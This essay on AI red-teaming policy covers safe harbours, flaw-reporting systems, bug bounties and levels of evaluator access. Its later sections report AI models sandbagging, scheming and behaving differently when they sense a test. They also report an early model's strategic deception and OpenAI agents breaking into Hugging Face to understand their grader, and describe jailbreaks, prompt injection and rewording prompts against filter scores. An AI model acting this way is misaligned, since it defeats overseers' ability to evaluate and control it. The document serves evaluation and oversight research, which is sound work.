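Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives self-harm advice to teenagers. She invents a distressed fifteen-year-old and plans forty long conversations in that role. No real teenager takes part, so the test puts nobody at risk.

If a company has no safe harbour, only its ordinary terms apply, and a researcher who tests its chatbot by asking for harmful advice probably breaks them. The company's filters might close her account after ten conversations, when the chatbot has given harmful advice once. She then can't tell whether it does so rarely or every day, and she may hesitate to publish because her paper would show that she broke the terms.

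A policy that covers only security research does little to help her, since harmful advice is not a security flaw in the usual sense. If the chatbot revealed another customer's messages during the twelfth conversation, the policy could protect her report of the leak but not the rest of the study. At Anthropic, she could email her results to the address for safety problems, but the paid safety programme would not help her because it concentrates on biological threats.

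If the company has a policy covering AI research, it authorises all forty of the researcher's conversations, provided the policy lists the chatbot. The company waives the terms she would otherwise break and promises not to sue. She reports the chatbot's advice privately and publishes after the agreed time. But an automated filter may still cut her off, because it flags requests for self-harm advice regardless of the policy. Only a technical safe harbour would let her finish, or at least get her account back.

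### When the two sides disagree about good faith

Security research is better protected, but a company and a researcher can still disagree badly about what good faith requires. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral, which had been working under Anthropic's bug bounty, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems.

Drawing on a draft report reviewed by The Washington Post, Yildirim (2026) writes in *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages. Cathedral called the result a warning to every company in America, and said it had followed good practice in security research and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

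Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact details and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Anthropic also said that the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, adds that, according to Anthropic, its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access that day.

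The two accounts of Cathedral's conduct are compatible, because a tester can open very few files and still fail to report some of them. Anthropic's policy forbids researchers from exploiting a flaw more than is needed to prove it, and also requires them to report any data they come across by accident. Cathedral could have obeyed the first rule and broken the second. Only a detailed record of what the agents did would show whether it did, and the press accounts contain none. Using AI agents makes compliance harder, because a rule to stop on seeing private data works only if the agent stops by itself or somebody is watching it closely.

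It is fairer to judge testers by what they did with their access than by whether they hoped to benefit. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders reportedly had a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic, while Anthropic had every reason to play down an embarrassing intrusion. Anthropic's policy protects people who test for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting flaws, but most professional testers also want money or a reputation, which is why bug bounties exist.

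A separate problem is that the weakness was in other companies' software. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excluded systems that third parties own or run, and directed researchers to follow those companies' rules. The exclusion makes legal sense, since Anthropic can't give permission to enter someone else's computers, but attackers ignore such boundaries. 凤凰网 reported that Alex Stamos, a security executive who read the report at the Post's request, thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His reported remarks did not address whether Cathedral had kept the rules.

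Neither account mentions a lawsuit. Anthropic closed the route the agents had used and disabled the affected software until its suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. So the intrusion led to repairs, although the two sides never agreed that it was good-faith research. A tester with less funding might still stay away after seeing a company accuse a startup valued at $1.4 billion of breaking its rules.

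### Objections and replies

Developers fear that a safe harbour would let criminals claim to be researchers. Its supporters reply that a court or reviewer can examine the tester's conduct afterwards, and that somebody who obtains instructions for a nerve agent and reports nothing has broken the rules and gets no protection. This is convincing for lawsuits, because a company can wait for the facts before it sues. The argument is less convincing for account suspensions, because the model may give out the instructions while the developer is still finding out who is using a suspicious account.

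Klyman and colleagues were right that foreign adversaries will look for flaws whatever the terms of service allow, but they went too far in writing that safety testing brings no additional risk. A sensible compromise would be to require an institution to vouch for people who test a model on weapons topics, and to rely on appeals for most other topics.

Vetting also costs money, and Longpre and colleagues suspected that access programmes were already neglecting applicants, partly for lack of staff. Reviewing only the accounts whose owners appeal is cheaper. In the earlier example, a company flagged 1,000 accounts, ten of which belonged to researchers. If all ten researchers and 90 other users appealed, staff would review 100 cases instead of all 1,000. Delegating the work to universities would save the developer more, but a university that is responsible for any misuse may become as cautious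 as the company's own lawyers.

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic reserves the right to change its policy at any time and keeps the old policy in force only for flaws that researchers have already disclosed, so a researcher who is halfway through a test when the policy changes isn't protected. HackerOne has a stronger rule, which bars retroactive removal, and describes a safe harbour as a binding commitment. American courts do sometimes hold a company to a promise that somebody reasonably relied on, but few researchers would want to risk a lawsuit to find out whether they are protected.

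A company also cannot stop a prosecutor, as the 2024 proposal admitted. Its authorisation should help against a hacking charge, which depends on access having been unauthorised. But it is no defence for tests that are illegal in themselves, and researchers who run those would need the government to protect them. A safe harbour also does not resolve some private worries. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned that researchers fear hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test.

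### Do safe harbours increase findings?

Advocates of safe harbours give reasons to expect more findings, but no measurements. HackerOne suggests that researchers may favour programmes with good protection, but gives no figures. The 2024 proposal is based on what researchers said about their fears. Software security has had safe harbours for much longer, and HackerOne describes its 2022 version as widely adopted. That shows that companies find the wording acceptable, but not that it led researchers to discover more bugs. The effect of a safe harbour is also hard to isolate, because a company may raise its bounties in the same month it adopts one.

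How much a legal safe harbour helps probably depends on the subject being tested. If 90% of capable researchers would test for ordinary jailbreaks anyway, a perfect legal safe harbour could increase the number who test by only a ninth. If fear of legal action means that only 20% would test a more sensitive subject, the number could in principle rise to five times as many. A technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension, might also improve the searches by letting a researcher finish, for example, forty planned conversations instead of ten.

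HackerOne is in a good position to test whether a safe harbour for AI research leads to more confirmed flaws. Its customers can adopt its AI safe harbour at different times, so it could compare the change in confirmed flaws per month after each adoption with the change over the same period at similar companies that had not yet adopted it. It would need to count confirmed flaws rather than all reports, since a more welcoming policy may also attract many worthless ones.

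## Reporting a flaw and getting it fixed

Suppose the researcher who posed as a distressed fifteen-year-old gets harmful advice from the chatbot in six of her forty conversations. If she posted those six on social media, the developer would soon hear of the problem, but so would anyone who wanted to copy the wording. Security researchers handle this dilemma through coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish after an agreed time. The AI field has been slow to adopt the practice. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judged that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind that for software.

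### Finding someone to tell

Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing reporting routes, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or could not tell which one applied to their flaw. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, which matters to researchers who fear losing their accounts.

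A developer can stall a report without refusing it by offering only a general mailbox and leaving the message there. Longpre and Appel (2025) complained in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many companies offered nothing better than an email address. Their post summarises a proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. The proposal's main parts are a standard report form, a disclosure programme at each developer, and a centre to coordinate work on flaws that affect several companies.

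The disclosure programme would have a web interface where people could report flaws anonymously and stay in touch with the developer while it reproduced and fixed them. The developer would also publish rules of engagement that set out what testers may do, and would protect testers who follow them from legal action. The programme would accept safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security holes, so the researcher could report bad advice to a teenager without first working out whether it counts as a vulnerability.

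### What the report has to contain

The proposed standard form has fields for the system and the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and tags that help the developer set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel also want a statistic showing how often the bad output appears.

Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need the exact model version, the mode it was running in, and whether the user reached it through the website, the API or another company's product. They also want the user's location, because laws differ. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name or leave a blank box for the other details. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. A longer form speeds up the developer's work but discourages people from filling it in.

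A report needs to include how often the flaw appears, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A conventional software bug often appears every time someone follows the right steps. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, described how Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce an AI flaw even with a clear report and a screen recording. The staff could not tell whether they were making a mistake, the report was wrong, or the flaw appeared only once in a hundred attempts.

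If a flaw appears with probability *r* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that a reviewer sees it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

The researcher saw harmful advice in six of forty conversations, so her estimate of *r* is 0.15. At that rate, a reviewer who tries five times has a 44% chance of missing the flaw. If a flaw appears once in a hundred attempts, a reviewer has only a 5% chance of seeing it in five tries and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. An overworked reviewer acting in good faith can therefore produce a false negative by closing the case after a few clean attempts.

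Her own estimate is also rough. With six cases in 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. So she should send the developer all 40 conversations, including the 34 in which the chatbot behaved well.

### Disputes over what counts as a flaw

The developer may reproduce the behaviour and still deny that it is a flaw. A program that crashes is plainly broken, but people disagree about what a chatbot should say. A public exercise in August 2024 showed how such disputes go when the developer wants the reports.

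*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day bug bounty at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an unusually open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The organisers wrote documentation that deliberately overstated what the model could do, and invited hackers to prove the claims wrong. Participants had to show that the problem they reported was important, that the evidence supported it, and that the behaviour contradicted the documentation. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports. The 495 participants prepared 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

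The panel returned most submissions at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that a hacker had shown one example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic weakness. Hackers are used to proving that a flaw exists by exploiting it once, but the panel argued that a system that behaves randomly will sometimes fail, and that a single failure does not show how often it fails.

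After complaints, the judges changed the rules during the first day. They offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. But participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, so the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the day. One security engineer objected to the original standard, benefited from the $50 tier, and objected again when it stopped covering jailbreaks. But he stayed, learned to collect broader evidence and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early payments.

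Some disputes were about whether an answer was harmful when that depended on why the user wanted it, or when it was taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. Other reports led the panel to discover that the organisers had connected OLMo to a separate filter, WildGuard, more loosely than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore. The hackers could not see this arrangement.

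A policy researcher noticed that the documentation seemed to endorse OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and changed the documentation to say that OLMo was not for legal advice. The change removed the contradiction, but the model still gave the same answers. McGregor and colleagues expect the warning to prevent harm among responsible users. The warning can do little for the many people who never read a model's documentation.

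Reporting a flaw was easier in this exercise than it would be through an ordinary company inbox. Volunteers helped participants improve rejected reports, and the software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts. The developer could also consult legal and other experts in the room. Many reports still fell short, which suggests that AI flaws can be hard to judge even when the developer is willing to hear about them.

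### What the bounties pay for

Companies avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance which flaws they will reward. In 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules told people to report problems with model behaviour through a web form, generally without payment. In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but might not count as security holes.

The programme focuses on agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text, for example on a web page, that hijacks a visitor's agent. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around the company's account restrictions. A safety team and a security team sort the reports and can pass them to each other.

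The table compares this programme with OpenAI's bounty for biological risks, Anthropic's safety bounty and Google's AI bounty. The information on Google's exclusions comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The information on OpenAI's top safety reward comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

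| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out | Top reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks; rule-breaking output without demonstrable harm | $7,500 | Same rules as OpenAI's security bounty |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Everything else | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement in the version before July 2026 |
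| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on a set of biological questions | Ordinary security flaws, which go to another programme | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after repair |
| Google AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of users' data, theft of model parameters | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, false statements | $20,000 or $30,000; press accounts differ | Reasonable notice before publication |

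SecurityWeek also lists prompt injection among Google's exclusions, but the forum post lists attacks that use it among those Google rewards. Both can be right if Google rewards reports of the damage an injection causes but not reports of the injection alone.

Brown and Jaycox gave Google's three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but staff cannot easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks. The last two are good reasons not to pay for every prompt that works, but weaker reasons not to pay for a general method, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic pay for in their biology programmes.

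Rewards in those programmes have grown. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in a later round, both for attacks on safeguards it had not yet released. OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026 and made its programme permanent. The 2025 version of OpenAI's programme paid the full prize only for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten test questions in a fresh conversation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000.

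OpenAI's safety programme requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. This keeps reviewers from chasing flukes, but an attacker may need only one success. If a malicious web page hijacks one agent in ten and 10,000 agents visit it, about 1,000 users are harmed. The forum post calls the threshold far too high and quotes a more flexible programme rule, under which less reliable exploits qualify if their impact is high and the researcher proves they are not flukes.

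According to the same post, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six flaws, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 by March 2026, but that programme had been running for almost three years. The two counts are hard to compare because the post is undated and puts the safety programme's start in July 2025, months before the public launch. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation for the low figure is that the systems are robust, but also suggests that few people may know of the programme or that OpenAI may interpret the rules narrowly. OpenAI does not publish a list of accepted and rejected reports, which would show which explanation is right.

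### How scope steers the search

People who test for money look for the flaws that earn it. At DEF CON, the number of individual jailbreaks grew when the panel paid $50 for each, and the security engineer turned to systematic failures after the payments stopped. These are the clearest observations available, though they come from one weekend and the second is about only one person.

Bounties have less influence on people who test for other reasons. Google found that many researchers kept studying jailbreaks even though it did not reward them, and that researchers asked the company to widen its scope. Google planned grants for selected researchers to study some of the excluded flaws. Academics who can publish a paper may not need a bounty, but freelance hunters have little reason to do work that no programme will pay for.

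Anthropic's paid programme doesn't cover the researcher with the forty conversations, and other companies probably wouldn't pay her either. Google treats harmful text as a content problem and sends reports of it to other channels. OpenAI might consider her report case by case if it showed a direct path to user harm and a discrete step that would fix it. Training the model to respond better to distressed teenagers is a sensible recommendation, but it is hardly a discrete step.

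Scope also affects the public record. Companies reasonably offer their largest prizes for finding the misuse they fear most, and a set list of biological questions makes the result easy to judge. But they will then receive few reports on self-harm or discrimination, and as with strictly enforced terms, people can mistake the lack of reports for evidence of safety.

### Too many reports

Reviewing submissions takes staff time, which gives developers a good reason to keep programmes narrow. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through the bounty for its open-source software because invalid AI-written submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google had already warned in March of a surge in reports, including some of invented or trivial bugs (Keverenge,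 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had ended their bounty in January 2026 for the same reason, according to the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026).

These programmes dealt with ordinary software bugs. Reporting of AI flaws is at least as vulnerable to the problem, because a chatbot can write large numbers of plausible jailbreaks and a reviewer may have to run each one many times.

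A developer can end up fixing fewer flaws when it receives more reports, even if more of those reports are valid. For example, a team that can review 100 reports a week might receive 100, of which 20 are valid, and find all 20. If AI tools then raise the weekly total to 1,000, of which 30 are valid, and the team picks reports at random, it will find about three valid ones.

Pausing or ending a bounty protects the staff but turns away people with real findings. The DEF CON panel started with the checks that took less effort and read a report in full only if it passed them. McGregor and colleagues also recommended a reputation system that sorts reporters by their past success, like that of Bugcrowd, the bounty company that handled the payments. This would stop persistent spammers, but it could also have shut out the security engineer, whose early reports failed but who later won the largest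 bonus.

The forum post suggests using a language model to grade submissions. That would be inexpensive, but if the grader wrongly rejected an unfamiliar flaw, no human would see the mistake. Automating the work of reproducing reported flaws seems safer. If reporters supply their prompts in a standard format, a program can run each one a hundred times on the named model and give reviewers the failure rate. This works only for flaws that can be shown in short exchanges and checked mechanically, so a human would still need to read the forty conversations with an invented teenager.

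### Warning the other developers

A flaw in one AI system often appears in similar systems. Wording that draws harmful advice from one chatbot may well draw it from three others, and only the researcher knows that all four are at risk. To tell all four companies, she has to find and complete four forms. If she tells only the first, it can fix its own product without warning the others. In the FLARE-AI survey, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

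An evaluator would send one report to the proposed AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would take over the work of informing the affected model developers, the companies that build products on their models, the services that host the models and, where necessary, government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would also set the publication date and consider requests for more time.

Setting that date is difficult when companies work at different speeds. Suppose three developers need 20, 45 and 120 days to fix the same flaw. If the centre publishes after 90 days, the slowest developer's customers are exposed to a publicly known flaw for a month. If it waits 120 days for that developer, the public learns about the flaw long after the other two have fixed it. A neutral centre could at least tell whether a repair is slow because it is difficult or because the developer has neglected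 it, which a lone researcher usually can't do.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting AI flaws. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and three yes-or-no questions at the start determine what else the reporter has to answer. The website then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in its development, and several organisations have committed to receive its reports. However, reporters must choose the recipients themselves, and FLARE-AI does not handle negotiations over when to publish. No one has yet measured whether it brings in more reports or speeds up repairs; its designers list that as future work.

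Sharing a report more widely raises the risk that the flaw leaks before it is fixed. Some evidence must not be shared at all. If a model produces sexual images of children, even keeping a copy as proof can be a crime, so FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not transmit the report.

### Publishing the flaw

An agreed publication date gives the developer time to fix a flaw and a reason to fix it before that date. Google pays researchers only if they give reasonable notice before publishing, but it does not claim control over what they then say. As Brown and Jaycox put it, "We buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement may keep dangerous methods from spreading, but it also stops other developers from learning from a flaw and the public from judging how long the repair took.

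OpenAI's first security bounty, in 2023, barred participants from publishing what they submitted, according to TechTarget. It noted that such terms let companies fix flaws silently and deny researchers credit. The FLARE-AI survey found that nine of 12 systems allow public disclosure, including OpenAI's later bounty form.

### Whether repairs follow

The most extensive evidence on what companies do with outside findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. They classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own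 safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The team found no such response in 154 cases (86%). Governments did little more. The study documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one involved binding action.

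The 86% measures public accountability, not unrepaired flaws. A company counts as not having responded if it fixed a problem the next day and said nothing, or if it announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. The sample includes only published evaluations, so it omits flaws that researchers reported privately and companies quietly repaired.

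In the first year of its bounty for generative AI, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across its other bounties. That rate is close to the 14% of Belfer findings that had a documented response only by coincidence, because the two were counted differently. Google included invalid reports in its total and counted fixes that outsiders may never have heard of. The Belfer team had already selected serious findings and counted only responses that companies publicly credited.

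The researcher can learn more about her own case by repeating the forty conversations after the developer announces a repair. If the chatbot now gives harmful advice in none of them, the true rate is probably below about 7%, but it could plausibly have been that low before the repair. To show that the rate had fallen below 1%, she would need about 300 conversations without harmful advice, and an account that stayed open long enough to run them.

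## What evaluators find with more or less access

If the chatbot behaved well in 300 conversations with the invented teenager, the researcher would know a good deal about how it treats distressed fifteen-year-olds on its public website. She still wouldn't know whether the model had improved or the developer had put a new filter in front of it, or whether the model had recognised the teenager as a test. To find out, she would need access that only the developer can give her. That access mainly affects *v*, the probability that a search reveals a flaw if one exists.

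### What a developer can grant or withhold

| What the developer can grant | A flaw that is hard to find without it |
|---|---|
| High query limits | A harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts |
| Visible reasoning | Deliberate failure on a test |
| Versions without safeguards | Weapons knowledge behind refusals and filters |
| Fine-tuning | A dangerous ability that a little extra training brings back |
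| Internals | Awareness of being tested that the model never mentions |
| Training data | Knowledge of a dangerous subject that nobody thought to test |
| Internal documents | A company test too weak to support the company's conclusion |
| Staff answers | Internal uses of a model that the company's monitors don't cover |
| Time | Anything that needs a purpose-built test |

A query limit matters most for rare flaws. An evaluator with 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators can reach firm results from fewer samples if they see the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words. For example, if an agent must answer yes or no when asked whether to delete a company's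 backups, the probabilities would show at once that it says yes one time in 10,000. These probabilities work less well for long answers, because a model can phrase the same bad advice in many ways.

Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that evaluators who could read this text identified sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and scheming that they might otherwise have missed. Without the reasoning, a deliberate failure looks the same as a genuine one. But the reasoning isn't always candid. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that when Apollo tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and asked whether it was in an evaluation, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". A model that writes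 its reasoning for evaluators to read may leave out the information they most need.

Developers can also supply a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, even harmful ones. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave one to biology experts and asked them how much its answers would help a novice. The public version would probably have refused many of their questions, so the experts would have learned more about its refusals than its knowledge.

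If a model seems to lack an ability, evaluators who can fine-tune it can train it briefly on worked examples to check whether the ability is really absent. METR (2024) gave three reasons for testing a model in an enhanced form: a thief or an employee might modify it, ordinary users might discover prompts that the evaluators hadn't tried, and the developer might have adjusted it to fail the evaluators' particular tasks.

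Documents can help an evaluator who runs no tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible so it could estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside organisations had the equipment to repeat this. OpenAI instead spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers, whose recommendations led it to change the training process. The reviewers could find weaknesses in OpenAI's method but had to trust that it had reported its results accurately.

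### How thin access misleads in both directions

With little access, a failed test is as hard to interpret as a refusal. Suppose a model fails 20 questions about growing a dangerous virus. It may not know the answers, or a filter may have blocked the questions. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may forbid the subject, or the model may be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). If the evaluator reports that the model lacks the knowledge when another explanation is right, her report is a false negative.

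Limited access can also produce a false positive, a report that overstates a danger. If the developer gives the same evaluator a helpful-only version but tells her nothing about the product's filters, she may get 20 good answers and conclude that the product would help a terrorist, even though it might block all 20 questions. Charnock and colleagues expect extra time and information to reduce false positives because evaluators can rerun doubtful tests and understand the setting in which people will use the model.

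Results from an early checkpoint can make the released model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In May 2025 Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. The finding was serious, but it did not necessarily apply to the version Anthropic released. Smaller changes can raise the same problem. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last safety tests and the release. Anthropic and Meta said they had released the same version they tested.

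### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels so that companies and evaluators can state more precisely what they have agreed. Each level combines access to the model, information about the model, and time.

At Access Level 1, evaluators can question the model before release, along with earlier checkpoints and helpful-only versions. They can read its reasoning and turn its filters on and off. The developer tells them the system prompt, the sensitive topics in the training data and how the safeguards work. They have at least 20 working days for the evaluation. Even so, Charnock and colleagues expect them to find mainly obvious vulnerabilities, and think this level suits minor updates or models that pose little risk.

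Access Level 2 adds grey-box access, which reveals some of the model's workings. The evaluator sees the filters' responses and the probabilities of possible next words, and can fine-tune the model on her own examples. She also gets a detailed description of how the company ran its internal tests. This level might suit a model much more capable than its predecessor.

Access Level 3 gives the evaluator full white-box access. She can inspect and alter activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works, and can use gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output. She also gets full internal reports, test transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and has more than 20 working days to use them. In January 2026, the authors knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a leading closed model.

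The levels are based on public documents and expert discussion, so a company may privately grant more access than its level reflects. They are still useful for comparing what companies report. The next table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence collected up to early June, including companies' survey answers.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
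|---|---|---|---|
| Longest access for any evaluator | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not given |
| Deepest access to the model | Helpful-only or base model | Filters disabled | Helpful-only or base model |
| Query limits | Higher than customers', but capped | Higher than customers', but capped | Higher than customers', but capped |
| Records of evaluators' tests | Not kept, on request and where feasible | Not kept | Not specified |
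| Tests finished before broad internal use | No | Not specified | Yes |

Disabling filters gives evaluators less access than providing a helpful-only model, because a model without filters may still refuse requests due to its safety training. OpenAI also gave evaluators early checkpoints and, where they needed it, visible reasoning, so their access to the model came close to Level 1. But three weeks is only 15 working days, which is too short even for Level 1.

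At least one evaluator could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but the index found no statement on whether outside tests came before broad internal use. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned no outside tests before release. The index found no public mention of any for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or the French company Mistral. OpenAI leads Meta on outside testing, but not on timing, because Meta finished its tests before most of its staff could use the model and OpenAI did not.

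### Evidence that deeper access changes the result

In early 2024 Stephen Casper and a large group of colleagues argued that black-box access could not support a rigorous audit. An evaluator can try only a few of the practically unlimited inputs a model accepts, and may never type the phrase that activates a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) added that evaluators should try to learn why a model behaves as it does, as well as what it does. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argued for going deeper than black-box tests.

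Casper and Tlaie both helped write the 2026 proposal for access levels, so it develops the argument of the earlier work rather than independently confirming it. The best evidence for that argument comes from experiments on models that anyone can download, in which researchers who altered a model's internals or weights found dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning had missed. Closed models may well behave the same way, but outsiders have had little chance to check.

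The argument for deeper access has become stronger since 2024 because models increasingly recognise tests. Working with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of the model o3 and watched what it did next. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when the researchers removed passages about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read replies would have reported the 13.2% rate in the first comparison, and could not have learned that it nearly doubled when those passages were removed.

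This is good evidence because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect. But it covers only one model, from 2025, and editing a model's reasoning may itself disturb its behaviour.

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so evaluators who can read that reasoning may still miss it. When Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unexpressed awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for expressed awareness. In other work, Anthropic used a method that translates activations into sentences and found signs of unexpressed awareness 16% of the time. When the company suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, some kinds of bad behaviour increased in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6.

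The rates are approximate, because nobody can ask a model to confirm what an activation means and different tools may detect different things. They also come from the developer's own experiments. Apollo Research wants external evaluators to have the tools that a company uses internally, including a version of the model with its awareness of testing suppressed. Apollo's business depends on such access, but the request is reasonable because a company that needs these tools to trust its own results can't expect outsiders to reach firm conclusions without them.

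In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described tests in which they had given Britain's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI several versions of their safety filters and non-public information such as the filters' design, known weaknesses and scores. According to Charnock and colleagues, this access helped the two bodies identify vulnerabilities more accurately, and the results helped the companies improve their safeguards.

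Seeing a filter's scores helps testers refine their prompts. Suppose a filter blocks any prompt that scores above 0.5 for danger, and a tester rewords a prompt so that its score falls from 0.95 to 0.6. A black-box tester sees only that both versions were blocked and may give up, while a tester who can see the scores knows she is getting close. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the British institute prototype safeguards, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of the models that monitor other models. However, the companies chose which successes to describe, and nobody ran the same tests without the extra information, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

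In one 2026 investigation, evaluators gained more access partway through. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. They had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back after their first report raised questions about how the company had put together the data. Their second report pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The investigators wrote in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the broader data had greatly strengthened the report.

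Investigators can misunderstand what they see on a short visit. The agents often used the word PHASEONE in their messages, and the investigators at first took it for a stage of a joint project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. If they had stopped after the first two days, they could have described the project fairly well but misunderstood who was coordinating it.

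The agents' reasoning also revealed their motive for attacking another company, which a record of their actions alone would not show. From about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would score their work, rather than steal the answers. The agents believed this program would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never built that check, which they could not have learned from the agents' reasoning.

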